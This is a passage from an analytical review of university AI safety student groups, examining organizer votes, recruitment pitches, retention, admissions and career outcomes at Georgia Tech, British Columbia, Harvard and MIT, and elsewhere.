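The vote on research projects was closer. Oxford's founders had thought their Labs worked well, but by 2024 groups that had tried their own research had seen at best mixed success. Organizers generally preferred to send members to outside programmes that supply mentors, such as SPAR and MATS, and to spend their own time on work that only a local group can do.

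The 8 to 3 vote for more outreach to faculty goes against Mukobi's early caution about professors. In the comments on the guide, an organizer at the University of Buenos Aires gave the example of a professor there who had emailed students for the new group, vouched for it and come to most of its sessions.

A vote like this is much more persuasive if the voters formed their opinions separately. Suppose each organizer has a 60% chance of being right about a claim. Each vote in favour multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. If all 11 voters judged independently, a 9 to 2 result would multiply the odds by 1.5⁷, or about 17. But if the nine all got their opinion from the same blog post, they should count as one vote. Against two independent dissenters, the odds would then fall by a third, making the 9 to 2 result weak evidence that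 the claim was false.

The groups' conclusions were only partly independent. Writing separately stopped one confident organizer from setting the tone of a shared draft, and people at OASIS voted on the claims before discussing them. This was a clear improvement on writing a guide by committee, but it could not remove earlier influences. Organizers had discussed their overall strategy together in June. Most groups taught from the same curriculum, and as the Anchorage Daily News article described, many of their leaders had received money from Open Philanthropy. They had also been reading each other's posts for two years. Since the claims came from the retrospectives, a good idea that no group had tried was unlikely to reach the ballot.

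The sample was also skewed towards successful groups. The compilers described the groups as among the top ones in the world, and four of the 11 universities they asked didn't send anything. The guide will also make the next survey harder to interpret. One commenter called it "insanely helpful" and was forwarding it to a friend who ran an AI safety group. If that friend agrees with the majority, no one will be able to tell whether the agreement comes from experience or from the guide.

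### How to pitch AI safety

The most one-sided of these votes was 9 to 0.5 for mentioning catastrophic risk in advertising. This seems to conflict with the technical pitch that Harvard and MIT had recommended. The disagreement is mostly about what students should hear first, because organizers at Harvard and MIT also wanted members to think about what advanced AI could do to humanity and covered it in their programmes.

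The Oxford group's founders found it surprisingly easy to interest people in AI safety without appealing to effective altruism or longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. This doesn't settle the case for the technical pitch, because a group can leave out both and still talk about extinction. In September 2022, Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists about a seminar and warned that failure to give AI human values could lead to "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", without mentioning either movement.

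Both pitches attracted many students. Harvard and MIT received more than 230 applications with the technical pitch, and 100 people completed Stanford's discussions after emails about extinction. The universities differ too much for these numbers to show which pitch works better.

A better measure of a group is whether its students end up caring about the risk. The University of Southern California organizer, whose students had seemed to like the coding assignments best, warned in a comment on *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* that many members were still not convinced that AGI threatened human survival. The organizer planned to spend more time on the argument. This is some evidence that a group can fill its meetings with technical material and still not get its main point across. Organizers at the University of British Columbia started with a broad definition of AI safety,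 and *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* lists "Communicate precisely" as one of their main takeaways.

The Buenos Aires organizers, by contrast, first presented their course as a look at AI's risks and effects on society, without emphasizing catastrophe. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research discovered a much larger subject and became a regular. She might not have come if the organizers had opened with extinction.

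Some of the support for naming the risk probably has little to do with recruitment. Organizers at OASIS thought it was important to be upfront about a group's purpose, and that can be right even if fewer people apply. They voted 8 to 3.5 against outreach that was as truthful as possible "including being ~doomy", but that wording combines honesty with tone, and most of them were probably objecting to the tone. They also accepted milder phrases such as "risks from advanced AI", so the 9 to 0.5 result is less of a break with Harvard and MIT than it first appears.

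The timing was also different. Harvard and MIT chose their pitch before ChatGPT was released, when a warning about extinction could easily sound eccentric. By the spring of 2023, Mukobi could point students to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, signed by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. The technical pitch may have been the better choice in 2022 but a worse one two years later.

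Groups' websites now tend to name the risk in some form. MIT AI Alignment describes its members as students "working to reduce risks from advanced AI", and the Virginia AI Security Initiative mentions existential risks. The Oxford group's later site, OAISI, opens by claiming that catastrophic risk from AI may be the defining issue of our time. Recruiting emails may differ from homepages, however, and MIT's organizers could still be emailing mathematics students about interesting technical problems.

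## Reports with career outcomes, 2025 and 2026

By 2025, some groups had existed long enough to know what their members had gone on to do. Georgia Tech's group is the most useful case because its organizers published two reports a year apart, and the second shows how the hopes in the first turned out. *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv, covers the academic year 2024–25. *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, which they wrote with seven colleagues, appeared in July 2026.

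### What a second report can check

In late March 2025 the group started study groups based on ARENA, a demanding machine-learning engineering curriculum for people who want to do safety research. Eight people had joined by the time of the first report, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. Yixiong and Parv thought it was too early to judge the study groups but found the materials extremely useful. They worried most about online attendance, and hoped to improve it by meeting in person with food and bubble tea.

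A year later the organizers had closed the study groups. Of the roughly 40 participants, only two still worked with the group. The organizers concluded that such a demanding curriculum doesn't work with so little contact, since students got mentoring only if they asked for it. That count would leave out anyone who finished the material and left for a job elsewhere, but the organizers would probably have mentioned it if many people had done that.

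The University of British Columbia's experience fits their explanation. Its group accepted 15 people for a seven-week ARENA programme in early 2025, with four hours of supervised work every Thursday evening, free dinner, and help from a PhD student who had worked through the curriculum. Few people dropped out, but they got only about halfway through the opening chapter, so good attendance did not mean they learned much engineering.

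Georgia Tech's research projects also disappointed. More than 30 students answered a call for researchers in April 2025, and six projects ran that summer with faculty mentors and experienced organizers as managers. A University of Chicago organizer commented that a similar arrangement had worked well there, and a Georgia Tech organizer replied that it was too soon to say. In 2026 the organizers described six projects they had mentored themselves, which may not be the same six. They expected two to produce something publishable, both much later than planned. Participants said they had lacked time, and the organizers thought it had been too easy to commit to a project and then slack off. The organizers also asked people to propose ideas to outside mentors and spend a week or two on them, but nobody continued afterwards.

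The plan to involve faculty went better. By 2026 the organizers had met about eight new professors and obtained a free conference room. At least six faculty members had also promised verbally to contribute to a research centre, though such promises are weak evidence of success.

An organizer elsewhere who read only the first report could reasonably have copied the ARENA groups.

### Georgia Tech's applicants and placements

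For 2025–26, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative gave unusually complete admissions figures:

| Introductory fellowship | Applied | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% |
| Autumn, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% |
| Spring, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% |
| Spring, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% |
| Whole year | 359 | about 169 | 47% |

The organizers believed they had missed several great applicants in the autumn for lack of room, and that they may have missed others in the spring. Because selection is "noisy", they recommend running more fellowships as long as there are promising applicants. This differs from the selectiveness that organizers had voted for in 2024.

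Georgia Tech's admissions almost allowed a test of that vote, because the group accepted a third of its applicants in the autumn and more than three quarters in the spring. If strict selection improves retention, the autumn cohorts should have kept more of their fellows. But the organizers published retention only for the whole year. Even with separate figures, the comparison would have been imperfect, because 41% of the autumn fellows met in person, against 69% in the spring.

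More than 15 members moved into paid fellowships or full-time roles between the two reports, including MATS, Anthropic's fellowship, and the Horizon Fellowship in technology policy. Dividing this figure by the 169 new fellows wouldn't give a success rate, because the two groups contain different people. Parv, for example, was already an organizer in 2024–25. He later completed the Astra fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, which measures what AI models can do. He is presumably among the 15, but he wasn't one of that year's new fellows. Most of the spring fellows had also finished only a few months before the report and had hardly had time to find a job.

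A real success rate would be the share of one year's fellows who later got placements. The group had 96 to 128 fellows in 2024–25 (16 cohorts of six to eight people), and the organizers could have counted how many had a placement by the summer of 2026.

Even that would not show the group's counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what its members would have done without it. The organizers noticed that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had been interested in AI safety early on. They therefore decided to concentrate on a few motivated people, and the group's leaders hold about four one-to-one meetings a week with newcomers. But people who are interested early are the most likely to have found the field by themselves. However, one reader commented that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them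 to AI safety, which they now work on full-time.

### Career intentions at British Columbia

British Columbia's organizers received 58 applications for their first introductory programme in autumn 2024 and accepted 32. They know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, out of roughly 50 people who joined any of the group's programmes that year. Josh, one of the two founders, guesses that the group played a causal role in at least some of these careers. The founders originally aimed to have at least four people working on AI safety within two years because of the group. They have met that goal only if at least four of the seven would not be working in AI safety without the group.

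*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes a test of the hypothesis that students put so little thought into their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would change many of their plans. After the first and last meetings, participants rated their agreement, on a five-point scale, with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI." The mean was 3.41 among 22 people after the first meeting and 3.69 among 16 after the last. The retrospective concludes that any effect was probably modest, which was less than expected.

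There may have been no effect. The survey was anonymous, so he could not compare each person's two answers. The first set of answers adds up to 75 points and the second to 59. If the 16 people in the second set were among the original 22 and nobody changed their mind, the six who left account for the other 16 points, an average of about 2.7. That is only slightly below the middle of the scale, and people who drop out of an AI safety course could easily be that lukewarm.

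The medians make this explanation less plausible. Both were 3.5, which means that exactly half of the respondents agreed with the statement each time (11 of 22, then 8 of 16). If nobody changed their mind, three of the six leavers must have agreed, accounting for at least 12 of their 16 points. The other three must then have answered 1, 1 and 2, or all 1. That is possible but rather specific, so some of the rise probably came from people who changed their answers or had missed the first survey. Either way, the share who intended to work in the field did not change. Asking people to write the same code word on both forms would have allowed their answers to be matched, which would have settled most of this.

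The founders' broad definition of AI safety also caused trouble. Because they welcomed people worried about anything from deepfakes to extinction, those who cared most about extinction were consistently outnumbered. Most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms, which was not why the founders had started the group. The founders now advise new groups that want to focus on catastrophe to start small, make that focus part of the culture, and expand later.

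*Reflections on building an AI policy student group* describes a similar problem at a George Washington University policy group in the spring of 2026. The founder had deliberately not required members to care about existential risk, and most of their memos covered subjects such as deepfakes and mental-health chatbots. The founder would now give superintelligence and extinction much more attention.

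The founder wrote down targets before the term, which makes the results easier to judge. One was for at least four members to get jobs in technology policy or at think tanks. By the end, three had done so and three more were waiting to hear, which the founder scored as a "probable success". The founder was also fairly confident that at least three members were now heading for careers in AI safety or policy who otherwise would not have been. This is a personal estimate, but few organizers give one. The job target covers more than AI safety. One of the founder's two favorite memos argued for lifting San Francisco's ban on using AI to set rents, and a job doing similar work would have met the target.

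### Retention in technical and policy programmes

In both the Harvard and MIT report and Georgia Tech's, policy programmes kept far more of their members than technical ones:

| Programme | Retention | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT, technical, 2022 | 46% | About 60 of 130 still attending when the organizers posted |
| Harvard and MIT, governance, 2022 | 93% | 14 of 15 continuing |
| Georgia Tech, technical, 2025–26 | 50% | Size of cohorts at the end compared with the start |
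| Georgia Tech, policy, 2025–26 | 85% | Same |
| George Washington, policy writing, 2026 | 42% | 5 of 12 finished a memo |

The measures differ too much for small gaps to be meaningful. Harvard and MIT's technical-course figure may have fallen further after the organizers posted it, and Georgia Tech's organizers call their own numbers rough. At British Columbia, 16 of the 32 people accepted filled in a survey at the last meeting, so at least half attended it. Keeping about half of the participants to the end may therefore be fairly normal for a technical course.

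The gap between policy and technical programmes is too large to be explained by differences in counting, but the subject may not be the cause. Georgia Tech accepted a smaller share of policy applicants than technical applicants in the autumn, and over the year 28% of its policy fellows were not students, compared with 12% of its technical fellows. George Washington's result suggests that policy students also leave when the workload is heavy, although finishing a memo is much harder than attending.

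Georgia Tech now plans to favour in-person cohorts because engagement seems easier to maintain in person. This may well be right, but the policy programme kept more people than the technical one, even though 63% of policy fellows met online, compared with 38% of technical fellows. The organizers could check this by comparing online and in-person cohorts within each programme and publishing the figures.

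They think discussion groups work best with five or six people. To allow for the losses, they advise starting technical cohorts with 10 to 12 people and policy cohorts with six to eight. Harvard and MIT's groups of 10, which had seemed large to a Stanford reader in 2022, would fit the advice for technical cohorts.

### Reading during meetings

Reading during meetings recurs in these reports from the beginning. Harvard and MIT's organizers built reading time into their meetings in 2022. They thought people understood more when they weren't rushing to finish the reading beforehand, and discussed it better while it was fresh. They had heard concerns that longer meetings would tire people out, but didn't find that they did.

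At OASIS in 2024, organizers voted 9 to 2 for reading during sessions, and nobody asked to discuss the question. Many groups, perhaps most, were still assigning the reading as homework. The British Columbia group had participants read silently for about an hour and then discuss for an hour, with no homework. Its founders thought their retention was strong compared with what they had heard from other groups, but they suspected that the free dinners might explain it.

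Georgia Tech's organizers are considering moving the reading "back in-session" and lengthening the meetings, which lasted 90 minutes in 2024–25. They say other organizers recommended this. Their fellowships had often suffered because people did not do the reading, and the founder of George Washington University's group had the same complaint.

Organizers at several universities have watched students arrive unprepared, so the problem is well established. Having students read in the meeting is a plausible remedy, and a group loses little by trying it, but none of these organizers published a comparison with cohorts that read at home. Georgia Tech is large enough to attempt one. If it split a year's 126 technical fellows in half, and about half of each group normally stayed, chance would often produce a gap of several percentage points between the shares that stayed. Only a gap of more than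 about 17 points would be clear evidence of a difference, or somewhat more if people in the same cohort tend to leave together.

### Whether there are enough jobs

In 2022, when many organizers were thinking of turning their EA clubs towards AI safety, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that fewer than 1% of members would get jobs in the field. Recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research had drawn about 100 applicants per position. The critic thought organizers should recruit for these jobs directly instead of building communities. An organizer from Georgia Tech's EA group answered that university AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are also hard to get.

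The 1% estimate looks too low for the groups that have reported since. Georgia Tech's 15 placements are about 3% of the roughly 520 applications it received over its two years, including those it rejected. British Columbia's figure is seven out of roughly 50, or 14%. However, paid fellowships are temporary, and Georgia Tech did not say how many of its 15 had permanent jobs. If only five did, its figure would fall to about 1%. Groups with no placements to report are also less likely to publish.

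The number of people finding work has also grown. Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organizations after going through its programmes, which include SPAR and its support for groups. It attributes a large fraction of these moves mainly to its own efforts, citing surveys before and after its programmes and the fact that many of the people had dealt only with Kairos. British Columbia's survey is a reason for caution about such surveys, at least where nobody matches each person's answers from before and after. Competition is still strong, with SPAR receiving 6,000 applications for its latest round and expecting to take well over 500 people.

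The critic's practical advice has held up better than the estimate. Georgia Tech's organizers now tell other groups to refer their most promising members to openings and send them to workshops. This is close to the recruiting the critic had in mind.

### Private advice and the number of groups

Organizers also get much of this advice privately. The British Columbia group started its own ARENA programme in early 2025, about a year and a half before Georgia Tech published its figure of two out of 40. Other groups had already warned it that people drop out of these programmes. Its founders chose their activities partly by talking with mentors from a Kairos programme.

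Kairos replaced that programme in July 2025 with the Pathfinder Fellowship, which also took over Open Philanthropy's funding for AI safety groups. A new group gets $500, then more once its organizers have drafted a budget. They have regular calls with an experienced organizer and can use a Slack community and a resource centre with dozens of articles on running a group. *Reflections on building an AI policy student group* reports that the founder of George Washington University's group spoke to a mentor every two weeks and spent four days at a retreat with other organizers in January 2026. Some of those organizers held a conference in Washington that April for 35 students.

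Kairos also runs the OASIS workshops for leading organizers. A mentor can ask about a particular campus and give advice that an organizer would hesitate to publish. But students can apply for this support only if they know it exists.

The latest count of groups is "nearly 100", in Kairos' *Head of Groups*, a job advertisement with a deadline of 25 September 2026. Kairos was already using that phrase in the autumn of 2025 and may not have updated it. In early 2025, Kairos had put the number at about 50. Other organizers had counted roughly 70 in 2024, so the two counts probably used different definitions. In the advertisement, Kairos also promises $9.5 million for the groups over two years.

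When the AI Safety Seeding Initiative launched in July 2026 to find students who might start AI safety groups, it reported that only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one.
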